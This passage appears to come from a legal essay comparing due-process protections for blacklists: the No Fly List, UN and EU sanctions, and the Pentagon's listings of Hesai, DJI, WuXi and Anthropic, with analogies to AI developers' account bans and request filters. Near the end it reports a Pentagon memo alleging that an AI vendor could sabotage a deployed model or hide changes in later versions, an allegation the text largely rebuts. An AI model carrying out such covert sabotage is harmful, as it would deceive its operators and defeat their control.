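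Ibrahim sued in January 2006. An appeals court opinion reproduced by the U.S. Department of Justice describes "stubborn opposition at every turn" to her requests for information. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder claimed that releasing the information could significantly harm national security, according to The Intercept (2014). Judge William Alsup upheld the government's secrecy claim for nearly all the classified documents, so Holder may have been protecting more than the fact that an agent had filled out a form incorrectly. But Alsup also found that disclosing the agent's error would not reveal any worthwhile methods or sources.

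Kelley learned of his error only eight years later, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him. At the trial in December 2013, the government conceded that she had never been a threat.

A duty to give reasons could have exposed the mistake much sooner. The complaint office worked from existing records and did not have to contact the agency that had nominated the person, so it could check a form without learning that the agent, Kelley, had meant the reverse of what he marked. To write Ibrahim an explanation, someone would have had to ask Kelley why she was on the No Fly List, and he had no reason to give.

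The central watchlist sends its entries to other databases, including ones that Canada and Australia use, so correcting one list was not enough either. Alsup ordered the government to search all its watchlists, delete or correct the entry, and confirm under oath that it had done so. He did not find that the form had caused her visa trouble, but he thought it was reasonable for her to suspect it had.

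### A complaint system that confirmed nothing

Ten people sued in 2010 after they were unable to board flights. By then, travellers could complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). It forwarded each complaint to the screening centre, which decided whether the person should stay on the list. DHS TRIP then wrote to the person that the review was complete. It neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list, gave no reasons and offered no assurance about future flights.

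In *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al*, Judge Anna Brown held that the process for challenging a listing violated both due process and the federal statute on how agencies make decisions (Brown, 2014). The government disputed how much travel matters, but Brown found that the plaintiffs had lost a great deal, including time with spouses and children, medical care, jobs and the chance to attend funerals.

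Much like the Oregon charity whose money the Treasury froze, complainants had been left to guess what to rebut. They also had to guess whether there was anything to rebut, because they could not tell from the letter whether they were on the list. An airline may turn away someone who merely shares a name with a listed person. That traveller needs to send proof of identity, whereas a listed person needs to answer an allegation.

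The government changed the system in 2015. DHS TRIP now tells people if they are on the list. Those who ask for more information get a second letter naming the criterion used to list them and, where security allows, summarising the unclassified reasons. They can reply with evidence. The screening centre then makes a recommendation to the head of the TSA, who decides and must give reasons as far as security permits. The person can challenge the decision in a federal appeals court.

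In response to Brown's ruling, the government also told several plaintiffs that they were not on the list, which they had needed a lawsuit to find out. According to the ACLU, the new disclosures cover US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so Ibrahim, who was neither, would still have had no guarantee of an answer.

### What the revised system has to disclose

Four US citizens whom the government kept on the list continued the lawsuit, which became *Kashem v. Barr*. The government alleged that two had trained with militants in Somalia and that a third had publicly supported terrorist violence. The fourth learned only that officials were worried about why he went to Yemen in 2010 and what he did there. All four deny being a threat.

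Fisher's opinion gives listed travellers fairly strong rights in principle. The government must normally provide all its reasons and the unclassified evidence, including anything in the traveller's favour. It may withhold a reason or a document only if the material is classified and truly bears on national security, and if there is no safe way to reduce the unfairness, such as an unclassified summary or disclosure to a lawyer with a security clearance. A judge should find out what the government has withheld and why, and examine its explanation critically.

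The four men still lost. They had received summaries but none of the original evidence, classified or unclassified, and Fisher was not persuaded that having the evidence would have helped them get off the list. The Oregon charity had lost in the same court for a similar reason.

In the Yemen case, the judges read the classified file and concluded that even a summary would reveal too much. The man could describe his whole trip, but he could not know which meeting or payment he needed to explain.

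### Whether the criteria are too vague

The plaintiffs also challenged the definition, arguing that the four criteria do not tell people which trips, friendships or online activities might put them on the list, or how likely an attack must be before someone counts as a "threat".

Fisher called the lack of specific conduct "a valid concern" but rejected the challenge. Courts already allow predictions of future crime, for instance when a judge decides whether to detain a juvenile before trial, and such predictions depend on too many factors to list in full. The plaintiffs replied that in those settings a court has first found good reason to believe the person committed a crime. Fisher treated this as an objection to the procedure, not to the wording of the criteria.

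His main, narrower reason was that anyone who trains with an armed group linked to terrorists should expect suspicion, so people accused of doing so cannot complain that the criteria might be unclear to others. The court did not decide whether the criteria are too vague for people accused of less obvious conduct. Under the same reasoning, a virologist could not challenge an AI developer's biology category as vague, because virology plainly falls within it. Joshua Quick, whose sample-preparation question may or may not fall within the rules, would have a better claim.

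This reasoning is hard to accept in the case of the man who went to Yemen. The judges relied on classified information to conclude that he had fair notice that his conduct would raise suspicion, but they could not tell him what that conduct was.

### Removal without an explanation

The U.S. Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) concerns Yonas Fikre, an American who travelled to Sudan on business in 2009. According to his complaint, FBI agents there told him he was on the list, questioned him about his mosque in Portland, Oregon, and offered to help get him off the list if he became an informant. He alleges that he refused and that the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. If his account is true, agents used the list to try to recruit an informant, a use that none of the four criteria allows.

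The government took Fikre off the list in 2016, during his lawsuit, and argued that the case was over. It later declared that it would not put him back on the list based on "currently available information".

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A defendant who stops doing something after being sued must show that they cannot reasonably be expected to resume it. The government had promised not to relist Fikre for what he had already done, but it had never said what that was, so he might be relisted for doing the same thing again. The government did not have to admit a mistake, but it had to show what it would do in future.

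The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case* reports that the government had warned that letting such cases continue could force it to disclose classified information. The ruling is provisional and does not decide whether the original listing was lawful, but it stops the government from ending a lawsuit simply by removing the plaintiff from the list. An AI developer that restores an account without explanation leaves the user, like Fikre, unsure what to avoid.

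### How often the watchlist is wrong

In 2007 the Justice Department's Inspector General tested 105 entries on the wider terrorist watchlist that had been through routine quality checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. A record with a wrong date of birth can still describe a dangerous person, so this figure does not measure how many of the people listed were innocent. It is also old and does not cover the No Fly List separately.

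The wider watchlist includes more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says that the GAO's earlier review that year produced 24 recommendations to seven agencies. A bill published by Bill Sponsor would require the Department of Homeland Security to check each of its initial nominations for errors and audit its nominations of Americans every year.

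Even a thorough audit could only establish whether the evidence in a person's file justified the suspicion. If someone on the list never attacks anyone, the ban may have prevented an attack, or the person may never have been dangerous. AI developers face the same problem with the requests they block.

### Prediction and secrecy

Two experts for the Kashem plaintiffs, a sociologist who studies risk assessment and a forensic psychiatrist, knew of no method that reliably predicts terrorism. Part of the difficulty is that terrorists are so rare that even a very accurate method can be wrong about almost everyone it flags. Suppose that 100 of 10 million travellers are planning attacks, and that a test catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. These numbers are invented, and the real list should contain a smaller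 share of innocent people because officials start from intelligence about particular people.

In *Big Data Blacklisting* (2015), the legal scholar Margaret Hu argues that screening people against government databases treats them as guilty until they prove their innocence. Hu thinks better complaint procedures are only part of the answer, and that courts should also ask whether government may restrict basic liberties on this kind of evidence at all. The Kashem plaintiffs raised a similar objection, but Fisher held that they had brought it in the wrong court. Hu's description fits how Ibrahim's bad entry spread between databases better than it fits a listing based on an informant's report about one person.

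In *Mrs. Shipley's Ghost* (2013), Jeffrey Kahn raises concerns about official discretion by comparing the list with the work of Ruth Shipley, who ran the State Department's passport office until 1955 and could keep Americans from travelling abroad with little outside control. People knew that Shipley made those decisions, but a listed traveller may not know which agency nominated them.

The government's argument for secrecy is strongest before an airline has refused someone boarding. Alsup accepted that notifying people when officials list them would help terrorists plan, since a group could give the task to a member who had not been notified. He compared the watchlists to secret investigations of organised crime. Once an airline has turned someone away, that person already suspects they are on the list, so confirming it reveals much less.

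The reasons for listing someone are more sensitive than the person's status on the list, because they can identify an informant or show what investigators have overheard. Secret and public facts may also appear in the same report, and separating them takes time. Alsup suggested providing an unclassified summary, and also that agents might interview the traveller about their concerns without revealing the details. An innocent person could then clear up a misunderstanding, although in some cases the questions alone might reveal too much.

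## United Nations and European Union sanctions lists

The United Nations Security Council keeps a list of people and groups associated with Al-Qaida and, since 2015, Islamic State. Like the No Fly List, it stops people from travelling, but it also freezes their money, and every member state has to enforce it. For the list's first ten years, listed people could not complain to anyone independent at the UN. Much of the pressure for change came from European courts, in lawsuits over the European Union's copy of the list.

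### How a name reached the list

The Security Council began these sanctions in 1999 to make the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden. It extended them to bin Laden and his associates in 2000, and in 2002 it dropped the link to Afghanistan, so people anywhere could be listed.

Any government can propose a name to a committee of all 15 Security Council members, which decides by consensus. In 2001 members had 48 hours to object, and silence counted as agreement. They often had little information, because the proposing government did not yet have to submit a detailed case and rarely wanted to share intelligence with 14 others. Once the committee agreed, every country had to freeze the person's assets and refuse them entry. From late 2002, governments could release money for food, rent and legal fees after notifying the committee.

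No court heard the listed person at any stage. To come off the list, a person had to persuade their own government to take up the case. Removal again required the committee's consensus, so the government that had proposed the name could block it.

### Kadi's first case

In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, at the request of the United States. The EU, which carries out UN sanctions on behalf of its member states, copied his name into its own regulation two days later, and nobody gave him reasons or evidence.

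Kadi sued in the EU's courts and lost the first round in 2005. The judges reasoned that a country's duties under the UN Charter outrank its other treaty obligations, and that a court reviewing the EU's copy of the list would in effect be reviewing the Security Council's decisions. They would intervene only if the measure broke one of the few rules of international law that allow no exceptions, such as the ban on torture.

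The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed this in September 2008. It accepted that it could not review a Security Council resolution. But the regulation that froze Kadi's money was an EU law, and EU law has to respect fundamental rights wherever its content comes from. Because the EU had never told Kadi why it listed him, he could not defend himself, and the judges had nothing to examine. The court held that the EU had violated his right to be heard, his right to judicial review and his right to property.

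Like the American courts in the Treasury cases, the judges did not require notice before a first freeze. The EU had to give its reasons at the time of the freeze or as soon as possible afterwards. The court left Kadi's freeze in place for up to three months because his listing might still prove justified.

Governments had a serious objection to this ruling. If each region's courts can remove names from the list, a financier can move money to wherever the judges are most protective, and a worldwide freeze no longer works. The court's answer leaves that risk in place, but the EU could avoid it by listing people only for reasons it can defend.

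### Back on the list within three months

In October 2008 the UN committee supplied a summary of its reasons, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, forwarded it to Kadi for comment. The summary linked him to Al-Qaida in several ways. He had helped run the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity that allegedly worked under an organisation from which Al-Qaida grew, and had appointed a man with alleged ties to bin Laden to head the charity's European offices. He had also held shares in a Bosnian bank where people "may have" planned an attack, and had owned Albanian firms that supposedly passed money to extremists.

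Kadi replied in November, admitting some of the business ties and denying that he had ever supported terrorism. The Commission had received only the summary, so it had no evidence to check his answers against. It relisted him anyway, in a regulation dated 28 November 2008 according to *Commission v Kadi*, a case summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). He had been given reasons and allowed to respond, but his money stayed frozen.

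The EU's General Court annulled this relisting too, in September 2010. It found the allegations generally too vague for Kadi to answer, and doubted that a freeze was still only a precaution after almost ten years. The Commission, the EU's governments and the United Kingdom appealed. Under the EU courts' rules, the annulment of a regulation has no effect while an appeal is pending, so Kadi's money stayed frozen.

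In July 2013 the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the appeals. Under its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013), a listing needs only one stated reason that is specific, supported by evidence and sufficient on its own to justify it. Once the listed person disputes a reason, the authority has to show that it is well founded. In the Oregon charity's case, the Ninth Circuit had put that burden on the charity.

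The Court of Justice disagreed with the General Court about what was wrong with the case for sanctioning Kadi. According to the case note *Commission v. Kadi*, it thought most of the reasons were detailed enough for him to answer, but nobody had produced evidence for any of them once he denied them. The allegation about Albanian firms was too vague because it identified neither the firms nor the extremists allegedly linked to them.

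The court also rejected the argument that the EU should simply copy the UN's decisions. European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains that EU authorities must examine "carefully and impartially" whether the reasons for a listing are well founded, and decide whether to ask the UN or the proposing government for more information. According to a press release from the law firm Carter-Ruck (2013), the listed person must receive at least the UN committee's summary of reasons.

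The EU can't force the United States to hand over an intelligence report. If a government shares secret evidence, the court may read it privately, decide whether the secrecy is justified, and consider whether a summary would be enough. If the EU can't produce any evidence, the judges rule on the material they have, as they did in Kadi's case. A government that wants the EU to keep a name on its list therefore has a reason to share some of its evidence.

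Kadi was already off the list by the time of this ruling. The UN committee had removed him in October 2012 after an independent review, a process that did not exist when he first sued, and the EU followed within days. The United States kept him on its own list until November 2014. The European judges found only that the EU had not shown that he financed terrorism, without deciding whether he had.

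### The Ombudsperson

The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, a little over a year after Kadi's first victory. Anyone on the Al-Qaida list can apply directly to the Ombudsperson, who is an independent reviewer.

The Ombudsperson first collects information from governments for about four months, and can extend this period by two months. A dialogue of two to four months follows, in which the Ombudsperson interviews the petitioner, usually in person, and puts the governments' concerns to them. The Ombudsperson then sets out the evidence in a "comprehensive report" to the committee. The test is whether there is enough information to provide a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing today, so someone who supported Al-Qaida in 2001 and has since broken with it can be removed from the list.

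At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments, and removal still needed consensus. In June 2011 the Security Council reversed the default. When the Ombudsperson recommends delisting, the name now comes off 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep it. The government that proposed the name can no longer block its removal in the committee, but it can ask to send the matter to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. During the five-year term of the first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, the committee never voted to keep a name against her recommendation, and no government asked to send a case to the Council. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays on the list.

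Lionel Dumont's petition to be removed from the UN sanctions list took almost 14 months, more than twice the State Department's 180-day limit. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's twenty-eighth report (2025), the petition went to the committee on 28 December 2023. Governments had six months to supply information, and the Ombudsperson's report on the case was ready four months after that. The Ombudsperson presented it on 23 December 2024, and the committee removed Dumont from the list 60 days later.

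The interview resembles what Judge Alsup suggested for travellers on the No Fly List, except that an outsider conducts it. A petitioner who cannot see an intelligence report can still explain a payment or a friendship if the interviewer knows to ask about it. What the interviewer knows depends on what governments share. By March 2025 the office had 22 standing arrangements or agreements for access to classified material, plus one ad hoc arrangement, and it was still asking other governments to sign.

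The petitioner receives a redacted copy of the comprehensive report, which is not published. In September 2024 a government outside the committee proposed publishing the reports on people who had been delisted. The Ombudsperson at the time, Richard Malanjum, favoured more openness only if it would not make governments less willing to supply information. Because the reports remain secret, other listed people cannot learn from earlier cases which arguments succeed.

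### Who gets off the list

By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions, and 105 had reached a committee decision. The petitioners won 72 and lost 33, a success rate of 69%. These decisions removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list. The committee has since delisted at least one more person through the same process, the Kuwaiti Hajjaj al-Ajmi, on 9 June 2025, according to a notice republished by Bahamas Customs.

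As with Anthropic's bans, the success rate of appeals does not measure how often the original decisions were wrong. Some petitioners belonged on the list when the committee added them but had changed by the time they applied. People with weak cases may also not apply. Malanjum suspected that many listed people, particularly in some regions, do not know the office exists. If so, the number of petitions is a poor guide to how many listings are doubtful. Lawyers helped in 64 of the 112 cases.

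The office has had trouble keeping up this standard of review. During the UN's cash crisis, the Secretariat could not pay for a trip, and Malanjum had to cancel interviews with a petitioner and a character witness. The trip went ahead after the committee extended the deadline by two months. Translators took longer over petitions and reports, which delayed decisions for people whose assets remained frozen. Malanjum worked on a consultancy contract that depended on budget approval. He announced in March 2025 that he would resign that October, giving early notice so that the UN could find a successor. The post had been vacant for almost a year in 2017 and 2018. The Security Council has extended the office's mandate to June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

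Some people leave the list without independent review. In October 2026 the committee removed three men at the request of the government that had proposed listing them, according to a UN press release in Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026). Their entries described one as a fundraiser for the Al-Nusrah Front, once Al-Qaida's branch in Syria, and the other two as the front's regional leaders. The committee announced no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the men had changed, the evidence had weakened or Syrian politics had shifted.

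Politics mattered in 2025, when the Security Council itself delisted Syria's transitional president and his interior minister. *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*, from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, reports that delegates welcomed the decision as a help to Syria's economic recovery. This was a sensible diplomatic use of sanctions, but a listed person whom no government needs cannot get delisted this way.

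### UN lists without an Ombudsperson

The Ombudsperson covers only the Al-Qaida and Islamic State list. People on the UN's other lists, including those for the Taliban, North Korea and Libya, can apply to a "focal point" in the UN Secretariat. The focal point had received 124 requests by March 2024, some of them repeat requests from the same person, according to the United Nations (2024). Later that year, the Security Council let the focal point gather information and deal with petitioners more directly, but did not give it the Ombudsperson's power to make a recommendation that takes effect by default.

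*Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* arose from a UN sanctions list targeting the former Iraqi government. The UN had listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi as the head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services. Switzerland froze his assets and those of his company, Montana Management, in 2004, and in 2006 it ordered them confiscated so that the money could go to Iraq. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court rejected the appeals in 2008 (Swiss government, *Switzerland breached European Convention in Al-Dulimi case*). Its reasoning resembled that of the EU judges who had ruled against Kadi in 2005. The Swiss judges checked only that the names were on the UN's list (European Sanctions, *ECHR says Switzerland sanctions violated right to fair hearing*, 2016).

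Al-Dulimi took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and whose rulings bind Switzerland. In June 2016 its Grand Chamber found by 15 votes to 2 that he had not received a fair hearing, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *ECHR finding that UN sanctions in Switzerland incompatible with international human rights*. The majority presumed that the Security Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it says so clearly. Since the resolution did not expressly forbid courts to review a listing, Switzerland had to make sure that his was not arbitrary.

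This reading seems generous, because the resolution told states to freeze the assets without delay and transfer them immediately. It let the judges avoid declaring that human rights law overrides the UN Charter, but it produced weaker protection than Kadi won. A court that looks for arbitrariness can uphold a listing on fairly little evidence, whereas the EU's judges require that the evidence support the reason given. Al-Dulimi faced the permanent loss of his property, which would normally justify closer scrutiny than a temporary freeze, and the court dismissed his claim for damages (European Court of Human Rights, 2016).

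### The EU's own lists

The EU copies the UN's lists and also keeps its own, which cover terrorist groups and people connected with governments such as those of Russia and Iran. The member states' governments add names by unanimous vote and must give each listed person a statement of reasons. For most of these lists, the statement appears in a few lines beside the name in the published law.

EU governments must also review their terrorist list at least every six months. Listings of individuals over Russia's war in Ukraine expire every six months unless all the governments agree to renew them. American terrorist designations, by contrast, no longer expire. A renewal is a new decision, and advance notice no longer lets those listed move their money, because it is already frozen. The EU must therefore disclose any new evidence before it renews a listing. The People's Mojahedin Organization of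 Iran won a case on this ground in December 2008, and EU governments took it off their list the following month, more than three years before the State Department did.

Renewal requires unanimity, so any government can block it. In March 2025 Hungary threatened to block the renewal of the Russia list, and the other governments agreed to remove several names. People can therefore be removed for reasons unrelated to the evidence, while someone without a friendly government may stay listed for years on the same few lines of justification.

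Winning in court may not keep a company off the list. EU governments had listed IRISL, Iran's state shipping company, for supporting nuclear proliferation. In September 2013 the General Court annulled the listing because the category covered support for a nuclear programme, and the evidence was that IRISL had carried military cargo in breach of a UN arms embargo. The judges added that the governments were free to change the rule. In October the governments widened the criteria to include companies that had broken the UN embargo, and in November they relisted IRISL. The EU's courts upheld the new listing in 2017 and again on appeal in 2019.

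After IRISL successfully challenged its classification, the governments changed the definition. They did so openly and before making a new decision, and there is nothing strange about sanctioning a company that ships arms illegally. But the same governments wrote the category and decided who belonged in it, as AI developers do, so they were able to sanction the company again about ten weeks after it won.

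### Hovell and Sullivan on what process achieves

In *The Power of Process* (2016), the legal scholar Devika Hovell argues that the debate about UN sanctions borrowed its idea of fairness from national courts without asking what fair process is for. She considers three purposes: reaching better decisions, respecting the person affected, and serving the wider public, which has an interest in how the Security Council uses its power.

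By these measures, Kadi's victory in 2008 brought him some respect, because the EU finally told him the allegations, but it did little for accuracy, because the EU relisted him without checking them. The Ombudsperson does better on accuracy, because the office can get information that governments would never give a court and can test it against the petitioner's account. It does worst on the public purpose, since people outside the process can't read the reports and so can't judge whether the committee applies its own criteria consistently.

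Gavin Sullivan, a legal scholar who has also represented listed people, is more suspicious of these reforms. In *The Law of the List* (2020), he follows the Al-Qaida list through the offices and databases where people use it, and argues that the list changes the law as it moves between them. He sees the Ombudsperson as part of that change, because the "reasonable and credible" standard made intelligence reports an acceptable basis for an indefinite freeze, although many of them would fail in a criminal trial. He also argues that better procedure made the list easier for courts and governments to accept.

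The UN emails each update to its sanctions list to private organisations as well as governments, and many entries are linked to a notice that Interpol circulates to police forces. The entry for one of the Syrian leaders removed from the list in October 2026 gave two possible years of birth and three possible birthplaces, so officials and banks in other countries had to work out for themselves whether a customer or traveller was the same man.

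The claim that fairer procedure helped the list to grow is harder to support. The Security Council did extend the list to Islamic State after strengthening the Ombudsperson, as Sullivan's argument would predict, but the group had seized much of Iraq and Syria by then, and the Council would probably have acted anyway. The delisting of 67 people by March 2025 is also evidence that the review is more than a formality. Sullivan's argument about the limits of the Ombudsperson's role is stronger. The Ombudsperson assesses whether a person fits the criteria for association with Al-Qaida or Islamic State, and anyone who thinks those criteria are too broad has to persuade the governments on the Security Council to change them.

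## The Pentagon's blacklists of Hesai, DJI, WuXi and Anthropic

Between 7 August and 25 September 2026, American courts ruled on the Pentagon's blacklisting of four companies. Three are Chinese. Hesai makes laser sensors for cars, DJI makes drones, and WuXi AppTec tests and manufactures medicines for other firms. The Pentagon blacklisted the fourth, the American company Anthropic, after it refused to drop two limits on military use of its AI models. The rulings differ on when the Pentagon has to hear from a company and on how broadly it may read the definition it applies.

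### The list of "Chinese military companies"

Congress first told the Pentagon in 1998 to identify "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, mainly firms that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, owned or controlled. The category then grew, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). In 2004 Congress added firms linked to Chinese ministries or owned by the defence industry. The present list dates from 2021 and also includes "military-civil fusion contributors", such as companies that knowingly receive state aid under programmes begun by China's military planners. In 2024 Congress added companies "affiliated with" the PLA and various state bodies, and defined affiliation as "close formal or informal association".

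A company can therefore qualify without making anything for an army. Congress wrote the definition, but the Secretary of Defense decides whether an informal association is close enough to meet it.

The Secretary publishes the list every year, and the statute does not require him to warn a company before listing it. Since the 2024 amendments, he has had to publish a justification for each name.

Congress has also made the consequences of being listed more severe. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to buy from listed firms, and it may not contract with anyone whose lobbyist also works for one. For biotechnology companies, being listed is the first of two conditions for being placed on a second blacklist, due by 18 December 2026. Once that list's restrictions take effect, federal agencies may not hire contractors that use a listed company's services for government work, so the company's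 customers will have a reason to leave.

### What a company must lose before due process applies

The constitutional right to a hearing protects life, liberty and property, but reputation alone does not count as any of these. So under the "stigma-plus" test, a company has to show damage to its reputation and something more.

The test goes back to a 1971 Supreme Court case. A police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding them to sell alcohol to a named woman. The posting shamed her and also took away a right everyone else in town had, so the chief owed her notice and a hearing first. Courts now accept two kinds of "plus". One is the formal loss of a legal right, such as the right to compete for government contracts. The other is a stigma so severe that it largely shuts a company out of its trade.

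Hesai relied on the first kind and won on 18 August. The government objected that Hesai had not named any contract it wanted but could not get. Garcia replied that the disqualification itself is the injury, just as the Supreme Court never asked whether the woman had planned to buy a drink.

Four days earlier, DJI had lost on the same question before a different panel of the same court. Garcia (2026) also wrote that opinion, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. DJI argued only that the listing had shut it out of its trade. It had lost two large customers, and several states had banned their agencies from using its drones. But DJI still led the market, with about 90% of global consumer sales by one estimate the court cited. The court contrasted DJI with a dairy company that sold almost all its products to the government and went out of business when officials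 decided it lacked integrity.

DJI was barred from the same Pentagon contracts as Hesai and could have made the same argument. Its lawyers mentioned the bar but did not base a claim on it, so the court treated the argument as forfeited. The different results do not mean that drone makers deserve less process than sensor makers.

The test is hard to meet for anyone who has other options. If an AI filter passes a biologist's question to a weaker model, the biologist would probably fail the test even if the developer were a government, because nobody publishes the block and the biologist loses no legal right.

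### What the Pentagon owed Hesai

Hesai sued four months after its first listing. During the case, the Secretary told the trial court that he had new information. On 15 October 2024 he took Hesai off the list and immediately put it back, citing additional reasons and evidence. Hesai saw the file only after this second decision was final.

Following its terrorist-list rulings, the appeals court held that Hesai should have seen the unclassified evidence and been able to reply first.

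One of the government's two reasons for not doing this was that a company warned in advance might spin off assets or hide its ownership. That can happen, but Hesai's shares trade publicly and it was already on the list, so a letter would hardly have alerted it. Garcia wanted an explanation specific to Hesai, and the Secretary had none.

Second, the government argued that the error was harmless because Hesai had not shown what it would have said or how that would have changed the result. The trial judge accepted this argument, but the appeals court rejected it, partly because the second decision rested on new reasons and on material that Hesai had never had a chance to rebut, so knowing the reasons for the first listing did not help it respond.

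The court sent the decision back to the Pentagon for a proper procedure but left Hesai on the list, as it had done with the terrorist groups. By then the Pentagon had listed the company again, in June 2026. This time it published its reasons, but Garcia remarked that it might have skipped the prior hearing again.

### Reasons that the company cannot read

DJI did win on one point, which concerned the section of the Secretary's report on how DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry. The Pentagon blacked out everything but the heading of that section in DJI's copy. The trial judge still upheld the finding, relying on other parts of the report and arguments from the government's lawyers.

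Garcia reversed this, because a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave. The hidden reasons might have had nothing to do with the facts the lawyers later picked out. The trial judge now has to reconsider the issue, and may read the classified version and consider whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it. An outside body reviewing a ban imposed by an AI company would also have to choose between judging the company's reason at the time and accepting a better one it found later.

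The court was much less strict about the Secretary's evidence. His finding that DJI received state aid relied on a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers" and that such centres enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that a company can qualify for aid without receiving it. Garcia thought the inference reasonable and gave no weight to a denial that came only from DJI's lawyers. A company that saw such an allegation before the decision could use its accounts to settle it.

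WuXi had plenty of contact with the Pentagon before its listing, but it did not know what it had to answer. It briefed officials in August 2024, replied to their written questions and stayed off the next list. In October 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told two congressional committees that WuXi should be added. The company did not know this when it met officials in November to explain again why it did not qualify for the list.

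In February 2026 the Pentagon released a list that included WuXi and withdrew it about an hour later. The Pentagon justified WuXi's inclusion in one sentence, which said the company was indirectly owned by the state body that manages government companies, and indirectly affiliated with the PLA and China's defence science agency. On 8 June WuXi wrote to dispute all three claims. Hours later the Pentagon posted the final list with the same sentence.

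WuXi learned the details only after it sued. An internal report based the ownership claim mainly on a 5.32% stake held through a fund of a state-owned aviation group. The link to the defence science agency consisted of five studies, or sets of studies, with universities the agency supervises. The link to the army was a single study by a WuXi subsidiary and the PLA's General Hospital.

On 7 August the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found all three grounds probably inadequate and barred the Pentagon from enforcing the listing while the case continues. Customers and suppliers had already cancelled contracts, and the judge thought a later victory could not repair that harm. The ruling rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside "arbitrary" agency decisions. The judge therefore did not decide WuXi's other arguments, that it had been denied due process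 and that the category is unconstitutionally vague.

WuXi ended up better off than Hesai, although Hesai proved a constitutional violation and WuXi won only a provisional order. A listing may stop if a judge finds fault with the reasons for it, but when only the procedure was faulty, courts have tended to let the government keep the name on the list and repeat the procedure.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

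American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how the relationship broke down. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the public one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see the military's prompts.

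In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth (the administration has renamed the Defense Department) replied that no supplier would have a veto over the military.

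The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was a definition challenge with the usual roles reversed. Anthropic had written two restricted categories, and the Pentagon, its customer, objected to the categories themselves rather than to a mistake in applying them. A customer who objects can normally only switch suppliers. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon do that, but the Pentagon could also blacklist Anthropic.

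On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The designation would treat Claude as a danger, even though invoking the law would treat it as essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media, said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and added, "This decision is final." The formal determination was dated 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed challenges in both on 9 March.

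### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then, the government's lawyers had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

Lin first found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly.

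The timing fits either account. Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public statement, which was also the day his own deadline ran out. Two documents are better evidence, and both support Lin's view. The memo lists public criticism among the reasons for the designation. In an email on 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. An official who believed that Anthropic might sabotage military software would have had little reason to send that email.

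Lin applied the Hesai ruling, issued nine days earlier, to the due process claim. Lin found that Anthropic met the stigma-plus test because the government had labelled it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The company was entitled to notice and a chance to reply beforehand unless the matter was urgent, and the government had not shown urgency. Secrecy did not prevent the government from giving notice either, since it later filed its whole record publicly.

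A reply from Anthropic would probably have mattered, because the company could have corrected a mistake in Michael's memo with one letter. Rahinah Ibrahim's wrongly marked form could similarly have been corrected in a conversation with the agent who filled it in. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. According to evidence that the government did not dispute, the company cannot reach a model once the military has deployed it. A deployed model does not change. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon tests before use. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn statement on 17 March but left it out of another a week later. By summer the government's lawyers were arguing instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

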